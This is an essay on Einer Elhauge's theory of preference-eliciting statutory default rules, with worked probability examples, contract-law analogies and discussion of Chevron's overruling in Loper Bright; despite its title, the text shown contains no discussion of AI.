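# Reading Unclear Statutes to Provoke Legislative Correction: Elhauge's Preference-Eliciting Default Rules and an AI Counterpart

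## Unclear statutes, default rules and legislative overrides

Courts apply statutes, the written laws that a legislature passes, but sometimes the wording doesn't settle a dispute. Suppose a statute grants tax relief to "orchards, vineyards and vegetable farms", and a hop grower claims it. The judge starts with the text and a dictionary, and finds that a hop field is none of the things listed, though it looks much like a vineyard. She then turns to the legislative history, meaning the committee reports and debates from before the vote, and finds that one sponsor wanted to help growers of every kind and another wanted to keep the cost down. She next tries the general rules that courts use to choose between possible readings, but they support both readings. She must still decide whether the grower gets the relief, and both readings remain plausible.

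Einer Elhauge, a professor at Harvard Law School, set out a theory in 2002 of what judges should do when a statute is unclear, and expanded it into a book in 2008. In the theory's most unusual part, he argues that a judge who cannot tell what the legislature wants should sometimes choose the reading more likely to make it respond with a new law, even when another reading seems slightly closer to its wishes.

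The general rules that the judge tried last are called canons of construction. Some concern language. Under one of these, courts treat a list as complete, so anything left off it falls outside the statute and the hop grower loses. Others carry a policy, such as the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Elhauge (2008), in *Statutory Default Rules*, repeats the old complaint that every canon seems to have a counter-canon. A court may also extend a list to unlisted cases when doing so serves the statute's general purpose, and then the hop grower wins. The canons also have no agreed order. Elhauge imagines the judge remembering a law professor who said that judges seem to invoke whichever canon leads to the result they favour.

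On the usual view, the judge must now decide for herself what would be best. Elhauge takes his statement of that view from *Interpreting Statutes in the Regulatory State*, where the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1989) wrote that the gaps in the traditional sources reveal "the inevitable failure of the agency conception of the judicial role". The agency conception is the idea that a judge carries out the lawmaker's instructions. When those instructions run out, the judge must bring in some principle of her own. Sunstein called this "a conceptual or logical claim", meaning that it doesn't depend on how wise judges are.

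Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules*, observes that people who disagree about nearly everything else in statutory interpretation share that premise. Scholars who distrust judges try to get more certainty out of the text, because they fear what judges will do with whatever uncertainty remains. Scholars who trust judges don't mind when the text gives no answer, and point out how readily a court can adapt an old statute to new facts. Both groups treat the judge as the legislature's honest agent while the materials provide an answer, and as a lawmaker when they no longer do.

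### What contract law does with gaps

Elhauge denies that this change of role follows, and he points to contract law, where judges fill gaps without it. When a contract for goods sets no payment date, courts hold that payment is due on delivery. They apply this rule because most buyers and sellers would want it, without claiming that the parties meant it or asking which date would be best for society. Elhauge teaches contract and corporate law, and he told Harvard Law School that he came to statutes as an outsider and found it odd that this way of thinking dominated his own subjects but not statutory interpretation.

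The payment rule is a default rule: it applies unless the parties have agreed on something else. With most such rules, they usually have not, according to *Autonomy Defaults in Contract Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). Similarly, a statutory default rule settles what an unclear statute requires unless the legislature clearly says otherwise. In *Preferences, Laws, and Default Rules* (2009), a review of Elhauge's book, Elizabeth Garrett describes the canons of construction as the default rules that statutory law already has. If judges choose and apply those rules to serve the lawmaker's wishes as well as possible, they remain honest agents even when unclear instructions force them to guess what the lawmaker wanted.

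Contract scholars at first assumed that default rules, which fill gaps in contracts, should supply the terms that the parties would have written themselves. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner disputed this in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). They argued that the law should sometimes fill a gap with a term that one party dislikes. That party then has a reason to bargain for a different term, and in doing so reveals information that the other side or a court lacked. They called such a term a penalty default.

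The standard illustration is an English case of 1854, the Court of Exchequer's *Hadley v. Baxendale*. The crank shaft of a steam mill at Gloucester broke, and the millers sent it by the carriers Pickford & Co. to Greenwich, where engineers needed it as a pattern for a new one. The carriers were slow. The mill stood idle for several extra days, the millers sued for the profits they had lost, and a jury found for them. The court ordered a new trial. Baron Alderson held that a party who breaks a contract must pay only for losses that arise in the usual course of things, or that both parties could have had in mind when they made the contract. For all the carriers knew, he reasoned, the millers had a spare shaft. (According to the report of the trial, the millers' servant did tell the carriers' clerk that the mill had stopped. Alderson proceeded as if the clerk had heard only that the parcel was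 a broken mill shaft and that the senders were millers.)

As a penalty default, the rule affects what the miller does before anything goes wrong. Suppose a late parcel costs an ordinary customer £5 and costs this miller £100. If carriers owed everybody the full loss, the miller would gain by keeping quiet, because he would get £100 of cover at the ordinary rate. The carrier would not know which parcel to hurry. Under the *Hadley* rule a silent miller recovers £5. To get cover for the other £95 he has to tell the carrier about the larger loss, and the carrier can then take more care, charge more or turn the job down. Alderson came close to this reasoning when he said that, had the carriers known the circumstances, the parties might have agreed special terms about damages.

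Scholars dispute how much theory the case can support. Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, objects that the theory treats the loss from a breach as certain when it is a matter of chance. The figures above make that assumption, since the miller knows about his £100 loss in advance. Later, Eric Posner denied that contract law contains any penalty defaults, and the economist Eric Maskin, in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, examined whether there is a theoretical case for them. Ayres answered both in 2006, pointing to dozens of applications in scholarship and in the law. Most of this dispute does not affect Elhauge's argument, which relies on the general mechanism that an unwelcome rule can make the better-informed party disclose what it knows. Contract law cannot settle whether a legislature behaves at all like the miller.

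### How statutes differ from contracts

A legislature that dislikes a court's reading of a statute can pass an override, a new statute that changes the result. If the judge refuses the hop grower, the legislature may add hop fields to the list the following year. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the US Supreme Court read federal statutes in favour of the trial rights of detainees at Guantánamo Bay. Within months, Congress passed a statute changing the result.

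Elhauge applies only part of the contract approach to statutes. He notes that parties to a business contract normally both want the term that makes the deal most valuable, because they can divide the gains through the price. A buyer who takes on more risk, for example, pays less. A court filling a gap in their contract can therefore look for the efficient term, though Elhauge allows that this works less well outside business, where people may care about more than money. Legislators have no such shared aim, and much of what they argue about is how much efficiency to give up for other goals. So a court with an unclear statute has to ask what its political system would have enacted had it considered the question, which Elhauge calls that system's enactable preferences, and the court will often be unsure.

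The court may also be unsure which legislature's preferences to consider. In a contract case it knows whose wishes count, because a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. But most of the statutes in force at any time were written by people who have since left office. If the lawmakers who wrote the tax relief would disagree about hops with those now in office, contract law gives the judge no way to choose between them.

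The eliciting idea depends on another difference between contracts and statutes, which is when they can be corrected. Parties to a contract have to make the correction in advance. Once the shaft is late, the miller cannot add a term, because the carrier's rights under the old terms have already vested. The *Hadley* rule therefore helps only people who foresee their own loss before they sign. Legislators can also act in advance, and some will draft more clearly if they know that courts will otherwise apply a default rule they dislike. But legislators can also amend the statute after a court has ruled, and the amendment can overturn the rights that the ruling created.

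This lets a default rule prompt legislators to address questions they had not foreseen. The drafters of the tax relief may never have thought about hops, and if so, the threat of an unwelcome reading could not have made them write about the crop. The ruling raises the question afterwards, in concrete form, and gives the losing side a motive to press for an answer.

Some losing parties may press the legislature harder than others. Suppose the hop growers have an active association, and the relief would cost so little that nobody at the tax office would trouble the legislature about it. If the judge refuses the relief and the legislature would have wanted to grant it, the growers will ask for an amendment within weeks. If she grants it and the legislature would have wanted to refuse, her mistake could stand for decades. A judge who has almost no idea which reading the legislature prefers therefore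 has a reason to refuse, provided that the two chances of correction differ enough and the harm in the meantime is tolerable. This reason has no counterpart in Hadley, where the rule prompts the miller to speak before the contract is made rather than to seek a correction after a judgment.

Overriding a court's reading of a statute is harder than replacing a default rule in a contract, though. Two contracting parties can replace a default with one sentence if they both agree. A federal statute in the United States needs the approval of both houses of Congress and, in most cases, the President's signature. Garrett accepts that the comparison with contracts is illuminating, but stresses how many people with different goals take part in legislation and how much procedure shapes what they can agree on. A court's reading may survive because the legislature is content with it or because it is too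 busy to change it.

### From the 2002 articles to the 2008 book

The idea that a court might prod a legislature by declining to fill a gap is older than Elhauge's theory. In *Agency Holding Corp. v. Malley-Duff & Assocs.* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a racketeering statute that let private parties sue but set no deadline for doing so. The majority borrowed a four-year limit from antitrust law. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning. He would have applied no deadline where state law offered no suitable one, and he remarked that this might prompt Congress to enact one. Ayres and Gertner cited his opinion in their 1989 article, which ended by suggesting that penalty defaults might also suit statutes. In 1999, Sunstein outlined a default-rule approach to statutes and called it "at least a reasonable place to start", but did not ultimately adopt it.

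According to Elhauge, nobody had yet systematically defended the approach. He circulated his own defence in July 2002 as two Harvard discussion papers, and the *Columbia Law Review* published both that December. The first article, on estimating preferences, deals with courts that can form a usable estimate of what a legislature wants, and leaves aside the possibility that the legislature will react to the ruling. The second, *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (2002), takes up that possibility. It tries to explain why judges follow the many canons that lead to results the legislature probably does not want and that make poor policy, when doing so risks an override they would presumably rather avoid. Elhauge argues that these canons serve to draw out a legislative response, and that courts apply them unevenly because the conditions for drawing one out are only sometimes present.

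Elhauge summarised the theory in May 2007 as a guest writer on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, and Harvard University Press published his book *Statutory Default Rules* in February 2008. On 3 March, Justice Stephen Breyer of the Supreme Court discussed it at Harvard with 13 other experts. The book combines the two articles into one system and devotes a separate part to the eliciting rules. Elhauge argues that courts should use such default rules, and that American courts largely do so already, whatever judges say or believe they are doing. He wants readers to judge these two claims separately. Garrett, in the *Harvard Law Review* the following year, thought the eliciting rules were a more significant contribution than Elhauge's treatment of legislative history. She did not believe that courts were following his system, and she doubted that judges could make the calculations that the eliciting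 rules require.

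## Enactable preferences and the order in which the rules apply

Before a judge can decide whether to provoke the legislature, she has to know which preferences she is trying to satisfy. Elhauge says they are enactable preferences, meaning those the legislative process would make law if it decided the question. In the US federal government, a position is enactable if enough members of the House and Senate share it and the President would sign it into law or could not stop it with a veto.

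The definition excludes several things that people might call the will of the legislature. A poll may show that most voters want tax relief for hop growers, but their preference does not count unless they have elected legislators who would pass it. A majority of legislators may want the relief and still have no enactable preference, because a hostile committee can keep the bill from a vote. Legislators' private aims do not count either. Elhauge considers legislators who would welcome an unpopular ruling because they could campaign against it. A judge should ignore that wish because they could never enact the result as a statute.

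Enactable preferences also differ from what the enactors meant by their words. If the drafters of a statute on "vineyards" never thought about hops, a judge looking for what they meant by the word may find nothing. A judge estimating their preferences asks instead how they would have settled the matter had it come up. She can draw on other statutes and the political history of the period, and she needs only a probability. For Elhauge, this justifies the use of legislative history, because committee reports can help show what several hundred legislators would probably have passed, even if they had no shared intention.

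Elhauge argues that judges should serve enactable preferences because, within constitutional limits, the process for enacting statutes is supposed to decide what is desirable, and judges are not. Judges already obey that process where a statute is clear. Other goals, such as keeping the law coherent and stable, matter to him only so far as they help to satisfy enactable preferences. One objection is that interest groups distort the process. Elhauge replies that anyone who thinks it too distorted to respect has no reason to obey clear statutes either, and that nobody can say a group has too much influence without a view of how much it ought to have.

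The reply about clear statutes leaves out the fact that legislators have voted on a clear statute but not on a judge's estimate of what they would do. Garrett, drawing on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, stresses that a law gets part of its authority from the procedures for developing and voting on its text.

### The four steps

Elhauge puts the default rules in a fixed order, and a judge moves down it only when the earlier rules give no usable answer. The judge first looks for official action that shows what the present legislature would enact. This can be either an agency's decision interpreting the statute or a later statute that reveals current preferences without amending the disputed provision. For example, Congress might re-enact a statute and leave alone an interpretation brought to its attention. Silence by itself normally proves little. Elhauge insists on official action because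 the law would otherwise change with every poll, and because judges free to guess what the legislature wants would be tempted to read their own views into it.

If official action reveals nothing reliable, the judge estimates the enactors' preferences using the legislative history. Her answer may change as facts change, even though those preferences do not.

When both estimates are weak, she considers an eliciting rule, provided that the chances of correction differ enough.

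Supplemental rules cover the remaining cases. If the wishes of a smaller political unit are clear, the judge follows them. Elhauge uses this rule to explain the canons that read unclear federal statutes to leave state law in place. Otherwise, judges choose the reading they think best among the politically plausible ones, and canons that favour common-law or constitutional principles keep their choices from diverging too much. The theory therefore does let judges apply their own views of good policy, but only as a last resort and within narrow bounds.

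The order also determines which canon comes first when several apply. A court should consider an agency's reading before the legislative history, and both before the rule of lenity, which Elhauge counts as an eliciting rule. A judge who can estimate with some confidence what the enactors wanted therefore has no reason to provoke a later legislature into correcting the statute.

### Why an enacting legislature might accept the first step

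Elhauge argues that a court can follow the current legislature's wishes and still be an honest agent of the earlier legislature that passed the statute, because the earlier legislature would agree to this if it had to choose one general rule for all unclear statutes, including the old ones that courts interpret while it sits. He imagines the legislature of 2000. If courts always follow the enactors, its wishes will govern its own unclear statutes when courts interpret them in 2100. If courts follow current preferences, its wishes govern every unclear statute that courts interpret in 2000, including those passed in 1900.

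Elhauge expects a legislature sitting in 2000 to prefer influence over how courts read unclear statutes that year to influence over how courts read its own statutes in 2100. The voters who elected it live under the rulings made in 2000, and few of them will be alive in 2100. Existing statutes also cover far more of life than the few it will pass. And if courts in 2100 cannot work out what it wanted, it loses nothing by giving up influence over them. The argument is weaker where a court knows the enacting legislature's preferences better than the present one's, which is a further reason to require official action as evidence of present preferences.

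Elhauge answers the objection that legislators care most about their own statutes by arguing that they have a stake in the statutes but probably not in the ambiguities. These usually arise because nobody foresaw the question, or because legislators chose not to decide it or were not interested in it. He doubts that even the Congress of the 1960s would have given up influence over all existing law to control, decades later, the minor questions its civil rights acts left open.

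Critics think that this misjudges why statutes are vague. Garrett points out that legislators often choose loose wording because they care a great deal and cannot agree on anything more exact. Droske (2008) gives an example in *Congressional Polarization Due to Maximizing Political Satisfaction*. To win over moderates, supporters of the National Environmental Policy Act accepted that agencies would not have to abandon existing procedures that served other environmental laws. In the *Calvert Cliffs* case of 1971, a federal appeals court read the word "appropriate" broadly and required new procedures. Legislators who had bargained over that point had a large stake in the ambiguity.

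Garrett also thinks the bargain offers a sitting legislature less than it seems to, because the legislature influences old statutes only where the right kind of official action exists. But the same condition limits what the legislature gives up, since courts fall back on the enactors' preferences where a later legislature has taken no official action. In those cases, the legislature of 2000 keeps its influence over its own statutes.

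Garrett's remaining evidence is harder to answer. Elhauge concedes that every legislature would like courts to follow its current preferences when reading old statutes while it sits, and to keep following its preferences when reading its own statutes afterwards. He rules this out as self-aggrandisement, and thinks the Constitution probably forbids it. Garrett observes that in ruling it out he is no longer describing what legislators want. No legislature has written a current-preferences rule into its code of construction, but by the book's own figures 80 per cent of state legislatures have directed courts, expressly or by implication, to the enactors' intent and the legislative history. The bargain makes more sense as a fair division of influence between successive legislatures than as a prediction of what any of them would choose.

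### Why the least likely reading can be the safest

Elhauge gives an example in which a judge who estimates preferences should pick the least likely reading of a statute. Of the three plausible readings, the right-wing one has a 40 per cent chance of matching enactable preferences, the left-wing one 35 per cent and the moderate one 25 per cent.

This example assumes that the readings lie one unit apart on a line, with the moderate one in the middle, and that a legislature's dissatisfaction with a reading equals the distance between that reading and the one it wants. If the judge chooses the right-wing reading, she has a 25 per cent chance of being one unit off and a 35 per cent chance of being two units off, so the expected dissatisfaction is 0.25 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 = 0.95. The table gives the expected dissatisfaction for each choice.

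| Reading chosen | If the legislature wanted the right-wing reading (40%) | If it wanted the moderate reading (25%) | If it wanted the left-wing reading (35%) | Expected dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Left-wing | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.05 |

This is because a judge who moves from the right-wing reading to the middle one does one unit worse if the legislature wanted the right-wing reading, which has a 40 per cent chance, and one unit better otherwise. In general, if the reading at one end has probability *p* and lies a distance *d* from the middle, moving to the middle changes expected dissatisfaction by *pd* − (1 − *p*)*d*, or (2*p* − 1)*d*, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. So the middle reading produces less expected dissatisfaction than either end unless one end is at least 50 per cent likely. This holds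 wherever the middle reading lies between the two ends. Elhauge proved the result in his 2002 article.

The percentages in the example apply only if the legislature would have made some choice. Suppose there was a 50 per cent chance of deadlock, and the three readings had chances of 20, 17.5 and 12.5 per cent. The judge would ignore the deadlock and double the other figures to get the percentages in the example.

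The proof also assumes that dissatisfaction adds up along the line, which may be false. If a licensing scheme is worthless unless it covers a whole trade, for example, its supporters might think half a scheme as bad as none. If every miss counts as one unit of dissatisfaction, whatever its size, the expected dissatisfaction is 0.60 for the right-wing reading, 0.65 for the left-wing one and 0.75 for the moderate one, which is now the worst choice. Garrett finds the proof persuasive but unrealistic, because courts cannot measure such odds and people disagree about which reading is moderate. Elhauge accepts that judges rarely have percentages in mind, and offers a rule of thumb instead, that a court may favour the middle ground when several readings are plausible. Appeal courts with several judges tend to do so anyway, since they need a majority. In *Bakke* (1978), a case on affirmative action,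 Justice Powell's middle position effectively became the law although the other eight justices disagreed with it.

All this assumes that the reading will stand. Once correction is possible, a moderate reading can fail to prompt it, because every side may be slightly dissatisfied but none dissatisfied enough to go to the legislature. An eliciting rule can instead select a reading at one extreme, even one that no likely majority would accept, because the legislature is more likely to replace it.

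### Whether anything is enactable before enactment

Garrett doubts that a legislature usually has one enactable preference before it enacts a statute. Congress seldom votes on a single policy, because party leaders combine policies into packages, and a provision that would fail alone can pass inside a large spending bill. A provision's chances also depend on the type of bill, since a minority of senators can block ordinary legislation with a filibuster but cannot filibuster a budget reconciliation bill. Conflicting policies may both be enactable in the same year, in different packages, and on some subjects no policy may be enactable. Before the 2008 presidential election, both candidates had voted against proposals to fund American troops in Iraq because of provisions about a timetable for withdrawal, so whether the funding was enactable depended on the rest of the bill.

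Garrett tests the idea on *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), in which the Supreme Court let the Environmental Protection Agency define a whole plant as one source of air pollution, where it had previously counted each smokestack. Elhauge regards such agency decisions as good evidence of current enactable preferences. Garrett asks whether a Democratic House would have passed the new definition, whether the Senate's 54 Republicans could have overcome a filibuster, and whether President Reagan would have vetoed the old definition. Perhaps neither definition could have become law in 1984.

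Later statutes are uncertain evidence for a similar reason. Droske borrows a model legislature of seven members, ordered from left to right, in which a bill needs five votes to get past a filibuster. The fifth member, a moderate, supports a statute as a whole but would have rejected one of its more left-leaning provisions on its own. A court that treats this provision as evidence of current preferences overlooks that the legislature could not have passed it as a separate bill.

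The objection is strongest against the current-preferences rule, which depends on what a legislature would do but has not done. It is weaker against the enactors' rule, because the enactors passed their statute in one particular way, and Garrett allows that what happened is knowable in principle. But if they never considered hops, a judge estimating their preferences is again imagining a vote that never took place. Elhauge argues that judges have to decide somehow, and that estimating preferences is better than ignoring them unless the estimates are worse than random. This is a good answer to the charge that judges estimate badly, but it does not answer Garrett's point, because an estimate can be better than a random guess only if there is a right answer.

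Eliciting rules avoid most of the difficulty. If a ruling provokes a new statute, nobody has to guess any longer, and Garrett agrees that the law then matches current preferences. But if several outcomes were possible, the ruling may have helped to select one of them, since it determined which side had to seek legislation and which side could block it. And if no statute follows, the country is left with a reading that the judge thought slightly worse.

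### Evidence from the courts, and the end of Chevron

Elhauge cites one figure as a sign that judges think about current preferences. The political scientists Lee Epstein and Jack Knight found that 70 per cent of the Supreme Court's private discussions of non-constitutional cases mentioned the preferences or likely actions of current legislatures or other parts of government. Garrett points out that the figure comes from the papers of two justices, William Brennan and Lewis Powell, for cases argued in a single term, 1983. She thinks this is far too little evidence to support a claim about the whole federal bench over decades.

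Justices may also mention Congress because they want to avoid an override, and Epstein and Knight used the figure to support a different theory of how judges behave. Elhauge answers that judges who cared only about their own policy views would have little reason to hold back, because Congress leaves most rulings alone and they would get their way until it acted. The figure fits both accounts, so it does not show which is right. Garrett gives more weight to the fact that judges do not say they are following the wishes of present lawmakers. A judge accused of imposing his own views could defend himself by saying so, and Elhauge does not explain why none has.

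Elhauge relied more heavily on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute it administered. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, used this freedom to adjust Medicare's payment formulas, as *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* recounts. Courts cited *Chevron* more than 18,000 times in forty years, according to *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025). Elhauge explained the doctrine as a way to track current preferences, because agencies respond to political forces. He explained its exceptions the same way. Courts withheld deference where political pressure had less effect on the agency's decision, or where the decision plainly conflicted with what the legislature wanted.

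Garrett had already found this account weak in 2009. She cited a study by William Eskridge and Lauren Baer of more than 1,000 Supreme Court cases, which found that the justices often did not apply *Chevron* where they could have. She also argued that an agency will set policy as close to the President's wishes as it can without provoking Congress to overrule it. Congress may have the votes neither to overturn such a policy nor to enact it.

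On 28 June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to use their independent judgment when interpreting statutes. It relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which courts "shall decide all relevant questions of law" when they review agencies. Elhauge had noted in 2002 that *Chevron* read this provision narrowly. He approved of narrow readings where a legislature tried to fix how courts would interpret statutes after it left office.

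Courts may still consider an agency's view, but they now give it more weight the more persuasive it is, which depends partly on careful reasoning and consistency over time. When an agency reverses itself after an election, a judge following Elhauge would treat the reversal as fresh evidence of current preferences, whereas under the present test it makes the agency's view less persuasive.

That leaves courts mainly with later statutes under the current-preferences rule, and Garrett thought they would seldom find one that helped. Courts will then probably turn to the enactors' preferences and the eliciting rules in more of the unclear cases, provided they still admit that statutes are unclear. *Loper Bright 2.0* (Kezele, 2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts on a court's choice of reading: "if it is not the best, it is not permissible". A judge could hardly call a reading "the best" if she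 had chosen it even though another seemed closer to the legislature's wishes.

She could still reach the same result through a canon. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026) reports that in the term that began in October 2024, the Court made heavy use of the traditional canons to find the original public meaning of statutes. Canons that Elhauge classes as eliciting can therefore survive, though the Court gives a different reason for using them. It is disputed whether the Court wants to serve Congress at all. The legal scholar Abbe Gluck (2025) argues that *Loper Bright* makes the Court look eager to carry out legislative intent, but that its practice in most other cases does not support that impression.

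Elhauge's argument about what judges should do does not depend on *Chevron*, but he wrote that a theory with no basis in existing doctrine cannot guide lower courts and can serve only as a plan for legislative reform. Congress could still adopt such a plan. Barczewski (2024) explains in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* that the *Loper Bright* ruling does not bind Congress, which could restore *Chevron* by statute, write more specific laws or delegate more expressly. On one view, the ruling is a penalty default that presses Congress to do so. Unless Congress restores deference, a judge who follows Elhauge's order of rules will have to consider an eliciting rule more often than Elhauge expected in 2008.

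## When the reading that draws correction is the better choice

A judge who reaches the eliciting step does not have to choose a reading that provokes correction. Her estimates of what the enactors and the present legislature wanted are weak, but a weak estimate is better than none, and departing from it usually does harm. As Elhauge explains, the court's reading is the law until the legislature acts, so a reading further from the legislature's wishes leaves it less satisfied for as long as that reading lasts.

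His book, as Garrett quotes it, therefore supports an eliciting rule only when three conditions hold. The court's estimates of enactable preferences must be unclear. There must be "significant differential odds of legislative correction", meaning that the legislature would be considerably more likely to correct one reading, if it is wrong, than the other. And the harm an unwanted reading does before it is corrected must be acceptable.

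Elhauge recommends the reading most likely to provoke an override only in some cases. In the abstract of his 2002 article on eliciting rules, he writes that courts should not apply these rules uniformly, because they help only where the difference in the odds of a legislative response outweighs the weak estimate in favour of another reading. In the companion article he confines them to "a limited set of cases", and in his book, by Garrett's account, he guesses that the Supreme Court uses them in perhaps a tenth of its statutory decisions.

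The overstated version would also lead courts to absurd rulings. If a judge held that vineyards get no relief under a statute that names vineyards, the legislature would certainly respond, but the ruling would contradict the text and the response would only confirm what everyone already knew. A court applying an eliciting rule chooses only among readings it already finds plausible.

### The argument, premise by premise

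Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. A judge with an unclear statute should aim to satisfy enactable preferences as well as possible over the whole time the statute applies, and not only on the day she rules.
2. Her estimate of those preferences is weak, so she gives up little by choosing a reading that seems slightly less likely to match them.
3. The legislature can change the result afterwards, and it would correct one of the two possible mistakes much more often than the other.
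4. When it does respond, the new statute shows what is enactable more accurately than her estimate could.
5. The harm done before the correction is smaller than the gain from having the right rule afterwards.

She should then choose the reading whose errors the legislature will correct.

A judge who thinks her job is to state the most probable meaning of the words will reject the argument at the start, because she does not accept that later events bear on her choice. A legislature's response is almost by definition more accurate than a judge's estimate of what could be enacted, since a statute that has passed was enactable. The argument also depends on the factual claim that legislatures correct some mistakes much more often than others. Without that difference the argument fails, and the larger the difference, the stronger the argument.

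### How different the odds must be

Simple algebra shows how far a difference in the odds of correction can outweigh the judge's best guess. This is a reconstruction of Elhauge's argument, and the notation is not his. Suppose that only two readings are plausible. Reading A, the judge's best guess, is what the legislature wants with probability *p*. Otherwise the legislature wants reading B. If the court wrongly chooses A, the legislature corrects it with probability *a*; if the court wrongly chooses B, with probability *b*. Assume that the legislature leaves a correct reading alone and, for now, that corrections are immediate and use no resources.

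The law ends up as the legislature wants if the court was right, or if it was wrong and the legislature corrected it. The chance of a good ending is therefore:

- *p* + (1 − *p*)*a* if the court chooses A;
- (1 − *p*) + *pb* if the court chooses B.

B is the better choice when (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) > *p*(1 − *b*). The left side is the chance that A, if chosen, would be wrong and stay uncorrected, and the right side is the same chance for B.

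In the hop case, let granting the relief be the best guess, with a 60 per cent chance of being right. Since the growers would press for a correction and the tax office would not, let the chance of correction be 10 per cent if the judge wrongly grants it and 80 per cent if she wrongly refuses it. (These figures are invented. Garrett notes that Elhauge's own illustration, an override rate of 60 to 90 per cent for eliciting readings, has no data behind it either, and that he claims none.)

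| Ruling | Right from the start | Wrong, and the legislature corrects it | Wrong, and the mistake lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant the relief (A) | 60% | 4% | 36% |
| Refuse the relief (B) | 40% | 48% | 12% |

Granting ends well with probability 0.64 and refusing with probability 0.88. The judge who refuses begins 20 points behind and finishes 24 points ahead.

Refusing also makes the legislature's silence more informative, because the growers then have every reason to complain to it. If the judge grants the relief and no amendment follows, the chance that she was right is 60 in 96, or 62.5 per cent, barely above her initial estimate. If she refuses and no amendment follows, the chance that she was right is 40 in 52, or 77 per cent.

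With the same chances of correction, refusing relief has the higher total until *p* reaches about 0.82. A judge who is 80 per cent sure that the legislature wants the relief would hardly call its preferences unclear, yet refusing still comes out ahead, with a total of 0.84 against 0.82 for granting. For that small gain, she would be wrong at first in four cases out of five, and a small error in her guess about the growers' influence would reverse the result. Elhauge's requirement that preferences be unclear is stricter than the algebra. It provides a margin of safety by keeping judges away from cases where the gain is slight and depends on figures they cannot know exactly.

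The condition can also be written as (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) > *p*/(1 − *p*), which shows that the difference between the two chances of correction can mislead. Suppose the legislature never corrects a wrong grant and corrects a wrong refusal 30 per cent of the time. At *p* = 0.6, granting yields 0.60 and refusing 0.58, so the best guess is the better choice. Now raise both chances by 65 points, to 65 and 95 per cent. The difference is the same, but granting yields 0.86 and refusing 0.97, because a wrong refusal is now only a seventh as likely to last as a wrong grant, down from 70 per cent as likely. An eliciting reading therefore works best where the legislature is almost certain to correct it if it is wrong, and a mild tendency to respond may not be enough.

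Garrett describes the formulas in Elhauge's book as depending mainly on two quantities: how likely the chosen reading is to provoke a response, and how certain the court is that another reading matches current preferences. The reconstruction reduces to those two if the legislature never corrects a wrong best guess (*a* is zero). B is then better when *b* exceeds 2 − 1/*p*. If a judge is 60 per cent sure of her best guess, the chance of correction must exceed one third for B to be better. The threshold rises to two thirds if she is 75 per cent sure, and to 89 per cent if she is 90 per cent sure. It is higher still if the legislature sometimes corrects a wrong best guess as well.

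The same reasoning can reverse the advice to choose a moderate reading. In Elhauge's example with three readings, expected dissatisfaction was 0.95 for the right-wing reading and 0.75 for the moderate one, assuming that either would stand. Suppose instead that the legislature would correct an unwanted right-wing reading 80 per cent of the time, because the people it hurts are well organised, and an unwanted moderate reading only 10 per cent of the time. The remaining dissatisfaction is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for the right-wing reading and 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 for the moderate one. The moderate reading is now the worse choice, even though it causes less dissatisfaction at first, because the legislature would usually leave it uncorrected.

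### What the wrong reading costs in the meantime

Corrections take time, and people live under the unwanted reading in the meantime. Suppose a correction recovers only a share 1 − *d* of the value of having the right reading from the start. If the question about hops will matter for eight years and the amendment takes two, *d* is 0.25. Granting the relief is then worth 0.6 + 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.63, and refusing it is worth 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.76. The delay cuts the advantage of refusing from 0.24 to 0.13. A delay of a little over four years, or *d* of about 0.55, would eliminate it.

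Elhauge requires only that interim costs be acceptable. In the algebra, they are acceptable, and the eliciting reading is worth choosing, when (1 − *d*)[*pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*] > 2*p* − 1. The right side is the best guess's initial lead, which is 0.2 in the hop case. The term in square brackets is the number of extra corrections that the eliciting reading brings, 0.44 per case, and each is worth 1 − *d*. As the judge becomes surer of her best guess, its lead grows and she can tolerate less delay.

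The interim cost depends on how much of the harm can be undone, as well as on how long the correction takes. A legislature that amends the tax relief can make the amendment retroactive and refund what the growers paid, which lowers *d*. A refund cannot restore a farm that its owner sold to pay the tax. Garrett considers interim cost the easier of Elhauge's requirements for a court to apply, but points out that trial evidence concerns the parties, while the judge needs to know about everyone the reading will affect before the correction.

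Correcting a ruling also takes up the legislature's time. Elmendorf (2010) calls this problem agenda displacement in *Refining the Democracy Canon*, a reply to a proposal that courts read unclear election statutes in favour of voters. To override a ruling, lawmakers have to fit the question into a crowded agenda, hold hearings, commission reports and work out a compromise that can pass. They could have spent the same effort on health care or the banking system. Critics of canons usually complain that overrides are rare, but Elmendorf's objection applies even when an override happens. To weigh the displaced work against the benefit of the ruling, a court would have to compare the importance of the question it raises with that of the questions it displaces, and he doubts that courts can.

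In the hop case, refusing the relief leads to an override 48 per cent of the time and granting it only 4 per cent of the time, so the eliciting reading makes twelve times as much work for the legislature. Its remaining advantage, after counting the two-year delay, disappears if each override displaces other legislation worth about 30 per cent of the value of settling the hop question correctly. Small questions may escape this problem because, as Elmendorf notes, a trivial ruling is unlikely to divert the legislature from other work, but such a ruling is also unlikely to be corrected. Elhauge cannot dismiss the problem, because it is part of his own argument that courts should follow current preferences. Garrett quotes him as saying that having to update old statutes by legislation "would crowd out other legislative activities".

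### Clearer drafting beforehand, overrides afterwards

The calculation so far includes only corrections that follow a ruling, but an eliciting rule can also lead the enactors to draft more clearly in the first place. If the drafters of the tax relief know that courts will treat their list of crops as complete, they have a reason to go through the crops one by one, or to add "and similar crops".

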